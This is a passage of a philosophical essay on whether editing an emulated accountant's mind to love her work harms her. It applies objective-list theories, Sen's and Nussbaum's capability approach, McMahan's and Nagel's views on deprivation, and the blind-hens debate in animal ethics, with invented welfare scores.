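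The edit may also have deprived Mira of an achievement. Before it, she hated two hours of her work each day and did them anyway, which could have been an achievement on Bradford's account. Now she has nothing to overcome. The firm could put some difficulty back by blurring the documents or disabling her calculator, but it would be strange to call that a benefit. Bradford can reply that difficulty is only one good among many and that other reasons often outweigh it.

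Sukaina Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), denies that achievements have to be difficult. A violinist who has practised a very hard piece for months may play it with ease and be proud of that. Bradford answers that his performance is an achievement by the standards of other violinists but not for him. The reviewer of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this answer would be harder to give about a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without great effort or much practice. Hirji's own test is whether an activity comes near the limit of the person's capacity, as the hard piece does for the violinist and a beginner's tune does not.

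Most of Mira's invoices are as easy for her as beginner's tunes are for a skilled musician. Uncovering a fraud spread across forty suppliers would be a greater achievement, even if she saw through it at once. The firm probably couldn't raise her score on Hirji's test by making her less intelligent so that ordinary invoices stretched her. Hirji discusses a songwriter who can write only mediocre songs after a concussion, and counts them as lesser creative achievements because they fall short of what she is capable of. If the firm reduced Mira's intelligence, she would seem more like this songwriter than like a beginner.

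Reaching every goal she has does not help Mira either. Hirji borrows Virginia Woolf's story of Shakespeare's equally gifted sister, Judith, who gets no schooling and little time to write, and so manages only middling sonnets. Hirji thinks it would be perverse to say that Judith would have achieved more if she had only ever hoped to write middling sonnets. Similarly, Mira reaches all her goals because the edit left her with only one modest goal.

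Reichlin is more generous, and says a goal needs a recognisable place in human life, so collecting stamps may qualify but counting blades of grass doesn't. Checking invoices surely has such a place. Mira might therefore score from 1, if nearly all her work is routine, to about 4, if she often has to work out how somebody is cheating.

### Adding up the goods

The table uses invented scores, with the lower figure for achievement and middling values for self-respect and virtue. The last three rows combine the scores in different ways.

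| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 4 | 1 |
| Friendship | 6 | 0 |
| Happiness | 5 | 9 |
| Pleasure | 3 | 10 |
| Self-respect | 5 | 5 |
| Virtue | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **28** | **30** |
| **Total of square roots** | **12.9** | **11.6** |
| **Lowest score** | **3** | **0** |

If the goods simply add up, the edit was a small gain. But this total may count some of Mira's cheerfulness twice. If happiness is largely a matter of feeling pleasure, listing both repeats the mistake Fletcher warns against with knowledge. Without the happiness row, the totals are 23 before the edit and 21 after, so the edit would be a loss.

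Simple addition also gives the tenth point of pleasure the same weight as the first point of friendship. One way to give each good diminishing returns is to take the square root of each score before adding. The first point of friendship then adds 1 to the total, while the tenth point of pleasure adds only 0.16. On this rule the old life is better, but edited Mira would be ahead, with 13.0, if the engineers gave her one friendship worth 2 points and changed nothing else. The result also depends on how sharply the returns diminish. If each score is instead raised to the power 0.8, which makes returns diminish more slowly, the two lives are almost equal, at 20.5 and 20.4.

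A third possibility is that a good life must have some of every good. If the threshold is 2, edited Mira falls short on friendship and achievement, and no amount of pleasure can make up for that. Fletcher takes no position on whether some goods are necessary. He also leaves open the opposite view, that some degree of any one good is enough, in which case Mira is well off because of her pleasure alone.

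Requiring a minimum of every good seems too strict. A hermit who paints, prays and grows vegetables would fail for lack of friends, and Reichlin allows that a good may be almost absent from a flourishing life. Diminishing returns fit better with most people's view that hermits miss something important but may still live well. Under that rule, Mira's life is good on balance and somewhat worse than her old one. Her well-being can't fall below zero, provided that lacking a good counts as zero rather than as a negative. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Christopher Rice argues that even unhealthy relationships and failed projects carry no negative weight of their own, so having no friends presumably carries none either.

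### Goods that leave her cold

Edited Mira might object to her zero for friendship. She remembers having friends, has thought about it, and doesn't want any. Peter Railton held that nothing is good for a person unless it would attract him at least a little if he were rational and aware of the facts. Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. Railton thought a view without it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

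To show why the requirement is appealing, Fletcher describes a kind of list that nobody should accept. It says that doing a particular kind of work is good for whoever does it, so people who loathed the work would still be well off. He notes that Socrates seems to hold such a view about the producers in Plato's *Republic*. A firm that accepted it could have left Mira hating invoices and still told her she was well off.

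Edited Mira meets Railton's conditions and friendship doesn't attract her, so if she is the person to consult, friendship isn't good for her. But the unedited Mira also met them, and friendship attracted her strongly. For started Mira, the only earlier person to consult is the dead accountant. Railton's conditions don't settle whom to consult, and desire theorists face the same difficulty when they ask what Mira would want if she were fully informed.

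Depression gives some reason to consult a person's earlier self about what is good for them. A depressed man may reason well and feel nothing for his children, and hardly anyone would conclude that they are no longer good for him. But he usually suffers from his indifference and wishes it would lift, whereas Mira is happy with hers. Those who would consult the unedited Mira may also be unwilling to accept her view of the work. She cares as little about matching invoices as edited Mira does about choir practice, so she would say that the work isn't good for edited Mira, apart perhaps from the pleasure it gives her.

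A list theorist could instead deny that a person's good has to attract her. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist has to say that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him, even though he doesn't want it, so a hedonist can't consistently raise Railton's objection. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory of well-being must allow people to be alienated from their own good. If he is right, alienation isn't a problem only for list theories. One could still think that a theory is less plausible the more alienation it allows, and list theories allow a great deal in Mira's case, since she is indifferent to friends, music and learning.

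Fletcher partly agrees with Railton. He argues that every good on his list includes a favourable attitude, since nobody can be friends with someone she feels nothing for, or achieve something without aiming at it. So he needn't say that an evening with two people who bore her would be good for Mira, but he does have to say that she would be better off if she cared about them. Reichlin objects that caring about a friend is different from already wanting friendship. Mira doesn't want to care, so Fletcher's claim about her good still doesn't move her.

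The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a hybrid reply, similar to Kagan's view, on which a listed good benefits someone only if she also enjoys or wants it. This satisfies Railton, because nothing that Mira neither enjoys nor wants can make her better off. It also leaves room for a complaint about the edit, since she used to have friends and enjoy them, and now she does neither. The hybrid reply seems the best of these, because it explains both why it would be pointless to make edited Mira go to choir practice and why her sister is right to be sorry that she no longer goes. Railton might still ask why a good that Mira could enjoy only after a second edit should affect how well off she is now.

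### Whose list is it?

Objective lists may reflect the tastes of the people who write them. Professors tend to include knowledge, and edited Mira would probably put accurate paperwork first.

Reichlin points out that the lists overlap a good deal, but he overstates this when he says they all include friendship, knowledge and achievement, since Fletcher's leaves out knowledge. Agreement among philosophers who have read one another is also weak evidence. Fletcher's better reply is that every theory faces the same charge. Hedonists have no deeper explanation of why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists cannot explain why it is good for people to get what they want. Rice adds, in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with a single good.

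Fletcher also proposes a way to test whether something belongs on the list. If two people have exactly the same goods, and one seems better off once she is given something extra, that is evidence that the extra thing belongs there. Suppose two copies of edited Mira have the same sixteen hours of pleasure and the same record of errors caught, but one is also fond of a friend and talks to him between invoices. Many people would say that the one with the friend is better off. A hedonist will suspect them of imagining that the friend makes her happier, and Fletcher accepts that one can sometimes explain away such judgements.

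Reichlin proposes that the listed goods share the property of being desirable, which on his account involves five conditions. Most people want the good most of the time. Most people who get it are glad of it, even if they hadn't wanted it. The satisfaction lasts. People who have overlooked the benefit can come to appreciate it, and people miss the good deeply when they lose it. On this account, an author who loved chess couldn't add it to the list for that reason, because most people live contentedly without it.

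Edited Mira lost her friends and doesn't miss them. Reichlin allows for exceptions, since his conditions concern what most people want and miss, and he says that a good is no less good because some reasonable person doesn't accept it. But what most people miss is weaker evidence about Mira, because engineers altered her so that she wouldn't miss it. Majorities are also easy to manufacture where minds are easy to copy, which was a problem for Mill's judges too. Reichlin can reply that he relies on basic features of human nature, not on a headcount. Bradford's explanation, that the goods are exercises of characteristic human capacities, also rests on human nature. Both are fairly good answers to the charge that the goods are a matter of personal taste, but they apply to Mira only if the human standard is still the right one for her.

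## Is she free to live otherwise, and does that matter if she never will?

The objective-list scores covered only what edited Mira has, not the other lives open to her. She can leave her desk whenever she likes and go back to the choir without penalty, so the firm could say she is freer than most people with jobs. Sen and Nussbaum measure how people are doing partly by their real opportunities, so their approach may support the firm, depending on what makes an opportunity real.

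### Fasting and starving

Sen calls the things a person does and is her functionings, such as being well nourished or singing alto. Her capability is the set of all combinations of functionings she could achieve, including the one she actually lives. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) focuses on functionings and capability rather than possessions because the same possession can be more useful to one person than to another. If two people own identical bicycles but one of them is disabled, they can't get around equally well.

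Sen's best-known example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both eat very little, so they have the same functioning with respect to food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Standard economics ignores this difference because it values a set of options by the option the person picks, so someone who loses every option except her favourite counts as no worse off. Sen thinks she may have lost something, and he marks the loss by writing x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. Suppose S contains invoices, choir practice and a day off, while T contains only invoices. Mira checks invoices all day in both cases, but invoices/S, checking invoices when she could have sung, is a different achievement from invoices/T.

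People sometimes act on this difference. Sen says he might normally prefer to read *The Times* but pick another paper if the government tried to forbid every paper except *The Times*. This breaks a common rule of economic rationality, that anyone who picks something from a long menu should also pick it from a shorter menu that still contains it. Edited Mira would never break the rule, because she would take the invoices from any menu and wouldn't care if someone removed the other options.

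Sen also suggests that choosing may itself be a valuable functioning. Edited Mira has this good every day if she thinks of the choir each morning and decides against it, but she hardly has it at all if she moves from one invoice to the next without making a choice.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) distinguishes internal capabilities, the skills and traits a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require external conditions that let her use them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under censorship has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one.

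Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that matter and holds that a decent society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. Sen doesn't give a fixed list. The last column of the table is a guess at how edited Mira stands.

| Capability | Roughly, being able to | Edited Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Life | live a life of normal length | While the firm keeps running her |
| Bodily health | be healthy, fed and housed | Yes, if reliable hardware counts |
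| Bodily integrity | move about freely and be safe from assault | Doubtful, since the firm could alter her again |
| Senses, imagination and thought | use an educated mind freely, and have pleasure | Yes |
| Emotions | love, grieve, and feel longing or justified anger | Doubtful |
| Practical reason | form a view of the good and plan her life | She can reason, but has little to plan |
| Affiliation | live with others and be treated as their equal | Doubtful |
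| Other species | live with concern for animals and nature | Doubtful |
| Play | laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Doubtful |
| Control over her environment | take part in politics, own property and work as a human being | Depends on the law and the firm |

Each nation sets its own thresholds, within limits, but no nation may make up for a shortage of one capability with a surplus of another. So the pleasure that put edited Mira ahead in the hedonist's sum can't make up for a shortfall in affiliation. (Whether a list drawn up for human beings fits an edited emulation is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

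Most of the doubtful entries depend on whether the edit took away Mira's opportunities or only her interest in them.

### Removing a wish and removing an ability

Suppose the engineers had instead left Mira's wishes alone and taken away her ability to fulfil them. She still longs for her friends and the choir, but she can no longer hold a tune or follow a conversation, and she can't rest because the edit keeps her alert all night. This is a plain loss of capability, and locking her out of the virtual hall would be another.

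| | Before the edit | Wish removed | Ability removed | Hall locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she sing? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the choir open to her? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does she want to go? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she go? | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Has she the combined capability?** | **Yes** | **Disputed** | **No** | **No** |

Mira stays away from the choir in all of the last three columns, much as a fasting person and a starving person both go without food. The Mira who no longer wishes to go is most like the person fasting, since she could attend and doesn't. But someone who fasts usually knows what hunger is like and has a reason to refuse food, while this Mira has no temptation to resist.

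A person can sing without wanting to, but friendship consists partly in caring about the friend, so the ability is harder to separate from the wish. Nussbaum's emotional capability is the ability to love, grieve and long for things, so an engineer who destroyed Mira's capacity for affection would have removed an ability and not merely a wish. One could test whether this had happened by having her spend an evening a week with her two old friends. If her warmth came back, the edit had removed only a wish, but if she was still polite and blank after a year, it had also removed an ability.

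Nussbaum's examples of internal capabilities include psychological states. She describes Vasanti, who left her violent husband, and lists Vasanti's skill in sewing, her new self-confidence and her freedom from her earlier fear. If losing a fear can add to what someone is able to do, a deep enough indifference could presumably subtract from it.

### When is an option real?

*The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov 2025) defines capabilities as what people can achieve "if they so choose". Taken literally, this means Mira has any option she would succeed at if she tried. By that test she has nearly all her old options. For example, the choir would take her back, and she still knows the alto lines.

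The test is too easy to pass. A man who is terrified of open spaces would reach the park if he set out, since his front door is unlocked and his legs work, but he can't bring himself to set out. Hardly anyone would say he is as free to go to the park as his neighbours. By this test, the firm could also remove any of Mira's wishes without reducing her freedom.

A stricter test adds that she must be able to come to try. She needn't be likely to, since a devoted father is free to walk out on his children even though he almost certainly never will. He would leave them for a month if he caught something infectious, so his staying responds to reasons. Mira might likewise leave her desk if a friend were in trouble, or if the invoices ran out one afternoon. If so, the choir is an option that she turns down, but if nothing short of another edit would move her, she isn't really free to join it.

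Mira could also ask the engineers to undo the edit, though it leaves her little reason to ask. The accountant's sister might still persuade her to try a week without it as a favour, and if that were enough, it would be hard to call the option unreal. The description of Mira doesn't specify whether she would agree.

Sen's definition instead looks at a person's actual ability to do the things she "has reason to value" (quoted in Robeyns, *The helicopter view*, 2014). This excludes trivial options, and it allows that she may have reason to value something she no longer wants. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. He may score well on measures of happiness or satisfied desire, but he still can't move about freely, and Sen counts that as a deprivation.

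Like this man, edited Mira is content without something most people value, but unlike her, he would probably accept a cure. According to a 2001 briefing paper by the ODI, a British development think tank, Sen's approach takes account of what people would choose if they had the choice. By that standard, the man's lost mobility counts against his situation, but Mira's lost evenings don't count against hers, because she has the choice and has made it.

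If Mira's reasons come only from what she now cares about, she has no reason to value the choir. But then destroying her voice as well would be no loss to her, which is hard to accept. If she has reason to value friendship whatever she happens to care about, Sen's test gives the result critics of the edit want, but it relies on a claim that objective-list theorists make and desire theorists deny. Either way, "reason to value" tells us which options count, and we still need a test of whether she has them. The best one seems to be whether she could come to try, because it explains what is wrong with the frightened man's situation without treating every firm commitment as a loss of freedom.

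### Making someone free by shrinking her desires

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin once described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He withdrew this description in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implies that removing a person's desires can make her as free as satisfying them would. He had compared people who escape frustration by giving up their desires to a man who deals with a wounded leg by cutting it off. Suppose that Mira wants eight things and the firm allows her three. If her freedom were the share of her wants that she could satisfy, it would be about 38%. The firm could raise it to 100% by editing out the other five wants, without allowing her anything new.

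According to EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, he also thought a government could get rid of troublesome questions about liberty by eliminating the desire for it, and he saw that prospect in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and in *Brave New World*.

Berlin preferred to measure freedom by counting the doors open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them. By this measure, a firm that locks the hall makes its workers less free, even if it then removes their wish to sing so that nobody complains. Mira's firm left every door open and removed only her interest in going through them, so on a simple count she is exactly as free as she was before the edit. Anyone who thinks the edit made her less free therefore needs a further requirement, something like that a person is free to do a thing only if she could come to try it.

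### Justice, unwanted options and paternalism

The capability approach may not have been designed to assess Mira's welfare. Nussbaum offers only a partial theory of justice and deliberately avoids any comprehensive assessment of how good people's lives are. If Mira fell below the threshold for play, Nussbaum would conclude that somebody owed her more, but that would not settle how well her life was going for her. Sen does want to assess the quality of life, but in his lectures on the standard of living, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he says that the approach defines a class of theories of valuation rather than a single theory. Someone could agree with him that lost options matter and still not know whether the ones Mira lost are worth more than 22 points of pleasure a day.

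Critics also object that the approach gives value to options nobody wants. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008) discuss the right to vote. If freedom is good in itself, this right may be good even for people who never use it or who would feel better if others made the decisions. Edited Mira might likewise feel better if others decided whether she stayed. If the firm reminded her every month of her right to leave, she might find the reminders a nuisance and ask the firm to cancel both the reminders and the right.

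Nussbaum answers that only central options deserve protection. A society need not worry about a child who never learns to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. Nussbaum counts play as central, and defends its place on the list by describing women who work all day at a job and then do all the housework, which leaves them no room for friendship or politics. Sen would have people choose capabilities through public discussion, according to the purpose at hand. That method looks less reliable for a workforce like Mira's, since the workers would happily agree to remove play from the list. Nussbaum avoids this problem by relying on the quality of the argument rather than the number of supporters, but this leaves her more exposed to the charge that she is imposing her own values.

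She replies to that charge that governments should offer opportunities without requiring adults to use them. She rejects Richard Arneson's view that a government may push people into healthy habits, because she and Sen value choice so highly. She makes an exception for respect, since she thinks a government shouldn't let people choose to be humiliated, and she notes that nearly everyone who uses the approach would forbid slavery even by voluntary contract.

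This reply works well when the missing opportunity is outside the person. The firm can keep Mira's place in the choir open and never mention it. The reply works less well when she lacks the ability to care, because the only way to supply that is to alter her mind, which she doesn't want. A capability theorist who insisted on reversing the edit would do to the edited Mira roughly what the firm did to the original one, though with a better motive. Nussbaum's principle seems to support, at most, offering her the reversal.

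### What an employer would owe her

Neither Nussbaum nor Sen wrote about employers of emulations, so this paragraph extends their views. The firm already lets Mira leave at no cost, but its promise is a weak guarantee because it also owns the machines she runs on. Nussbaum adopts the concept of capability security from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who argue that people should be able to count on their opportunities in future. When Vasanti lived on a loan from her brothers, they could have called it in at any time or turned her out of the house. A loan from a women's organisation was safer because she kept it as long as she made the payments. The firm could make Mira's freedom to leave more secure by paying an independent trustee enough to run her for several years after she left. At the invented cost of 1,000 a month, five years would cost 60,000. Merely editing Mira to feel safe wouldn't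 be enough, since Nussbaum says that a government can't provide security by bewitching people into believing they have it.

The exit should also include a way to reverse the edit. Keeping the old scan isn't enough, because running it would produce someone without Mira's memories of the invoice years, and the edited Mira would either go on as before or stop. The engineers would need to be able to restore her old wants without changing anything else, and they should test this before the first edit, while they can still decide not to make it.

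Nussbaum's tenth capability includes working "as a human being", which she explains as using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. Mira checks her invoices alone. The firm could give her colleagues to work with and some say in how she does the work without changing what she enjoys.

Periods without the edit would do the most to make her options real and are the hardest to justify. Suppose the engineers restored Mira's old wants for one week a year, left her memories intact, and asked her at the end whether she wanted the edit again. As with Mill's judges, her answer wouldn't be neutral, but the choir would be a real option for that week. If she said no, the firm would have to honour that, so it would have a financial reason never to offer the week.

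Edited Mira might well turn down the offer of a yearly week without the edit, and forcing it on her would be the kind of paternalism Nussbaum rejects. The firm could have avoided this problem by asking unedited Mira and making the week a condition of the edit, so that the week carried out her own earlier decision. It didn't ask her, which leaves it with the weaker option of repeating the offer and letting her sister argue for it. Started Mira has never lived without the edit, so the week would let her compare two ways of living, but it is less clear that it would restore anything she had lost.

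## Does editing a mind change the standard by which its life is judged?

Objective-list theorists and Nussbaum drew up their lists for human lives, so the firm could reply that the lists no longer fit Mira. Nobody thinks a contented dog is badly off for never reading philosophy, because a dog doesn't need it. If the firm has made a mind that needs only invoices, it is hard to see why that mind should be badly off without friends.

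McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, explains the dog's case by separating a creature's level of well-being from how well off it is at that level. A dog's level is low compared with ours, because it can't have achievements or much knowledge. But a dog at that level may be flourishing, while a woman at the same level would be very badly off. Whether a creature is well or badly off, which McMahan calls its "fortune", depends on comparing its level with some standard. (McTaggart, who thought an oyster could overtake a human being, is said to have left his cat asleep in his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat.)

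In the invented figures for Mira's life as a whole, the edit lowered her level from 50 to 30. The firm replies that the edit also changed the standard, so 30 is now as good as a life like hers can be.

The comparison with a dog is weak because no dog could follow philosophy, whereas the edit left Mira's intelligence alone and she could still read a Portuguese novel. She would be more like the dog if the firm had also removed her ear for music and her ability to grow fond of people. Oddly, on some standards the firm would have a better defence if it had removed more.

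### Judging her by her kind

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a good flute player is one who plays the flute well, and that a good human life likewise consists in doing well the activity characteristic of human beings, living by reason. Philippa Foot applies a similar idea to all living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). On her account, an oak with shallow roots is defective because of how oaks live. Foot recalls a doctor describing a patient, perhaps a lobotomised one, who was happy all day picking up leaves. She remarks that it would be strange for the kindest of fathers to arrange such an operation for his healthy child.

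Grau's *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (2015) quotes a passage in which Nussbaum calls the species norm the "appropriate benchmark" for a creature's chances of flourishing. She says a severely disabled child's life is tragic in a way that a chimpanzee's is not. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she also argues that learning a little language is a frill for a chimpanzee but important for a disabled human with the same abilities, who has to live among people who talk.

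Both Miras fall short of this standard, whatever their histories, if their kind is humankind. Biologists decide species membership by descent, and an emulation has no cells or offspring. But Grau points out that "human being" is also an everyday moral idea, as when people object to nationalism by saying that we are all human beings. Both Miras remember a human childhood and think like human beings, so they probably count as human in that sense.

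McMahan thinks it is a mistake to judge how well off an individual is by the norm for its species. His main example is a chimpanzee he calls the Superchimp, which engineers give the mind of a ten-year-old child. Years later, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. By the norm for its species it is no worse off than they are, but McMahan thinks it is plainly unfortunate, as a child would be after the same loss. He then imagines enhanced chimpanzees breeding until they outnumber the rest. The norm for the species would rise, and by that norm the ordinary chimpanzees would become badly off although nothing in their own lives had changed.

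Copying would make such shifts easy, just as it would let the firm manufacture a majority of Mill's judges. With enough copies of edited Mira, the typical emulation would want only invoices. Nussbaum could answer that she doesn't set the norm by what is typical, since she requires someone to evaluate which of a species' abilities are good. But then the evaluation determines the norm and the species adds little, so we are back to objective lists and the dispute about who writes them.

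Grau defends a mixed view, on which a creature can be deprived by falling short of its kind or of what it could itself have been. The Superchimp is deprived only in the second way and the brain-damaged child in both, and Grau is inclined to think that this makes the child worse off. He also notes that McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), allows comparisons with groups such as a person's nation or social class, which makes it hard to see why species should be the one group left out. The mixed view seems better than either standard alone. It implies that edited Mira is deprived in both ways and that started Mira is deprived at least as a human being.

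### Judging her by what she could do

McMahan imagines that a stroke reduces Bertrand Russell to the level of a contented dog. He thinks Russell would then be much worse off than a man born with the same reduced abilities, although both are human and live the same way. Russell's current abilities can't be the standard, because he may be doing as well as his damaged brain allows. McMahan therefore compares Russell's life with the best life that his highest abilities made possible.

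Suppose that the best life Mira's mind could ever have had scores 50 and that her life now scores 30. If the edit removed only her wishes, a life of 50 may still be within her present abilities, in which case she falls 20 short. Now suppose that the firm cuts deeper, so that her life scores 28 and the mind she has left can have no better life. Judged by her present abilities, she no longer falls short, so the firm has turned a badly off worker into a flourishing one by making her life worse. By McMahan's standard, which uses her highest abilities, she falls 22 short, and this is the more sensible answer.

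The highest abilities a creature has had can't be the whole standard, though, because an infant whose brain stops developing at three months never had higher abilities to lose. McMahan also counts the abilities a creature had the potential to develop, but he gives lost potential less weight than lost abilities, since Russell seems worse off than the infant. He concedes that he can't say exactly what counts as potential. A drug that supplies a missing brain chemical seems to awaken potential that was already there, while grafting in new brain tissue seems to add potential, and he finds no clear line between the two.

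The line is even harder to draw for emulations, since any change an engineer makes to one is a change to stored data. If Mira has the potential for everything an engineer could give her, she has the potential to love forty languages, and so does every other emulation, so all of them are badly off. We might instead count only what an engineer could restore from the accountant's scan. Started Mira would then be badly off until the firm deleted the scan, but deleting someone's backup surely can't improve her fortune. Her past potential must be what matters, and it isn't clear how much of the past belongs to started Mira.

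### Nagel's contented infant

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets his few remaining wants, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most people would call this a severe misfortune, chiefly for the man himself. Yet a real infant in that state isn't unfortunate, and the man was in it himself at three months old. Nagel concludes that to find the misfortune we have to consider the person he was and the person he could be now, as well as the "oversized baby" in front of us. On this view, what is good or bad for someone depends on his history and possibilities as well as on how he feels at the moment.

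This is the best answer to the firm's dog example when the worker is the edited Mira. She had friends and a choir, and would have kept them if she hadn't been edited. She doesn't feel the loss, but that doesn't prove she lost nothing, any more than it does for Nagel's man. She has lost less than he has, because she kept her memory and intelligence. A hedonist may reply that Nagel just assumes that something can be bad for a person who doesn't suffer from it. But Nagel supports this claim by suggesting that people suffer when they discover a betrayal because it was already bad for them, and the hedonist has to explain their suffering some other way.

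Started Mira is a harder case, since Nagel says that a loss must have someone who suffers it. Beethoven's childlessness, for example, was not a misfortune for the children he never had. Nagel also says that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning, but that lives with different beginnings belong to different people. Whether started Mira lost anything therefore depends on when she began. If she began when the firm first ran the edited file, a life with the choir was never one of her possible lives, and she lost nothing. If her life began with the accountant's, forty-four years before the scan, the edit deprived her of the choir just as it did edited Mira.

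Nagel's remarks on freezing help a little. He thinks that people frozen for three hundred years and then revived could regard what followed as a continuation of their lives after a sharp break in experience. Someone who thinks of the scan as a frozen accountant should say that she woke up without her love of singing, while someone who thinks of it as a recipe should say that the firm used it to make somebody new. The scan is like a frozen person in that it holds the accountant's memories, which Mira had when the firm started her, but it is like a recipe in that the firm had already run it once and could run it again.

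Suppose the engineers have time to restore either edited Mira or started Mira, but not both. McMahan describes a similar case of two infants with the same limited minds, one of whom was brain-damaged and the other born that way. He thinks it more important to repair the damaged one, and suggests that we pity them equally only because we lose sight of their histories. Restoring edited Mira first has some appeal, but that may be because her two old friends knew her as an emulation and would like her back.

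| Standard | Edited Mira | Started Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Good lives for her kind | Falls short, if she counts as human | The same |
| Best life her present mind allows | Falls short only if she could still come to care | The same |
| Best life her mind ever allowed | Falls short | Falls short only if the accountant's past is hers |
| Best life an engineer could give her | Falls short, as everyone does | The same |
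| Life she would otherwise have had | Depends on what the firm would have done | Also depends on whether the unedited person would have been her |

Most of what divides the two Miras is in the third row, where the answer for started Mira depends on who she is.

### Did the edit end one life and begin another?

Nagel has "some doubt" whether the injured man still exists. Someone could have the same doubt about edited Mira, and argue that the woman who loved the choir is gone and that the worker in her place has lost nothing. Walker's *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008) discusses a similar worry about people who use technology to become far more intelligent.

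If being the same person is a matter of memory, edited Mira is the same person, because she remembers the choir from the inside. But some people would give more weight to what a person cares about. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian nobleman who means to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her to think of any later self who wants it revoked as someone else. Parfit thought the mental links between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees. Edited Mira keeps nearly all the links of memory and skill but few of desire and affection.

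This doubt doesn't help the firm. If Mira survived the edit, she lost 20 points, by the figures used above. If the edit was deep enough to end her, the worker at the desk lost nothing, but the earlier Mira lost all 50 points of the life she would have had, so the accountant's sister would be right to mourn her and mistaken to feel sorry for the worker. The firm would then have to answer for something close to killing Mira, and the 30 points that somebody else now enjoys wouldn't offset that.

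If the engineers could restore Mira's old wants, the earlier Mira would be more like one of Nagel's frozen people than like a dead woman. Nagel doesn't think we should pity such people merely for the time they spend frozen. But her friends might be old or dead by the time she came back.

### Blind hens

Philosophers have argued for decades about a version of this question in farm animals. Laying hens in large flocks peck out one another's feathers and sometimes turn to cannibalism. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared sighted hens with a line blind from hatching because of a natural mutation, following the birds from 20 to 28 weeks of age. The blind hens laid more eggs on less feed, had less damage to their feathers and combs, and showed no sign of extra stress. No commercial breeder had taken up the idea by 2014, but writers on animal ethics have debated it since 1999. Thompson's *Are Blind Chickens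 the Answer?* lists removing some of a bird's behavioural drives as one possible strategy, which is roughly what the firm did to Mira.

Bernard Rollin used the Greek word "telos" for an animal's nature, which the veterinary scientist John Webster calls the "pigness of a pig". Rollin thought we must respect the interests that follow from this nature, but may change the nature itself if the animal would be happier. "Telos is not sacred", he wrote in 1995. Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, quotes his principle of the conservation of welfare, which is that engineered animals should suffer no more than their parent stock did. Mira easily passes this test, since the accountant's first emulation hated two hours of every working day. The principle as Shriver quotes it covers only suffering, so it would also permit an edit that took away every pleasure.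 Rollin elsewhere counted pleasure as well, and Mira also passes that test by the hedonist's sum.

Later evidence suggested that blind hens fare worse than the 1985 study had implied. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes two further studies of chickens with other inherited forms of blindness. The blind birds kept together less, walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into one another. Adults blind from hatching spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, against 21.2% for sighted hens. In one of the studies, which was unpublished, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died in their first two weeks, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that the blind hens in the 1985 study did well by comparison because the sighted hens were pecking one another so badly. Blindness also seemed to make hens worse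 at staying with other birds without reducing their desire for company.

Mira has no hidden wish for company because we stipulate that she has none. An actual firm couldn't stipulate this about its workers, and it might approve an edit after a short trial, much as Ali and Cheng formed their view of blind hens in only eight weeks. It would also be tempted to compare its edited workers with the unhappiest unedited ones.

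Sandøe and colleagues also describe a difference similar to the one between the two Miras. A vet who neuters a cat has taken something from that cat, but breeders who produce a hen that is blind from the start have not taken sight from any hen, because no sighted version of her ever existed. (A later section covers whether creating someone can wrong her.) Sandøe and colleagues conclude that if such a change improved an animal's life, and no better option was available, its opponents would have to explain what was wrong with it. Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, finds that attempts to justify people's unease about such changes repeatedly rely on fallacies or assume their conclusions. Ortiz, in *Beyond Welfare*, thinks that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to stunt the normal functions of its species, even when doing so would improve its welfare.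 That reason concerns how we should treat the animal, and doesn't show that a contented blind hen is badly off.

Webster objects that a breeder who looked only at suffering could go on to remove a pig's awareness altogether. Rollin's principle, as Shriver words it, would allow that, since a pig that feels nothing can't suffer. A hedonist who counts pleasure as well as suffering needn't prefer this pig to a happy one, but would have to prefer it to a miserable one.

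### Curing people by editing them

If editing a mind fully resets the standard by which its life is judged, any deprivation can be remedied either by supplying what is missing or by removing the need for it. A warden who keeps a man in solitary confinement can let him out, or can edit him so that he no longer needs company. An owner with ten thousand lonely emulations could edit one and replace the others with copies of it, which would probably cost less than giving them a virtual hall to meet in. The edit needn't even make the prisoner happier. It could leave him with a faint, flat contentment, as long as his mind was no longer capable of anything better. Few people would accept that release and editing are equally good for him, which is a strong reason to deny that an edit fully resets the standard.

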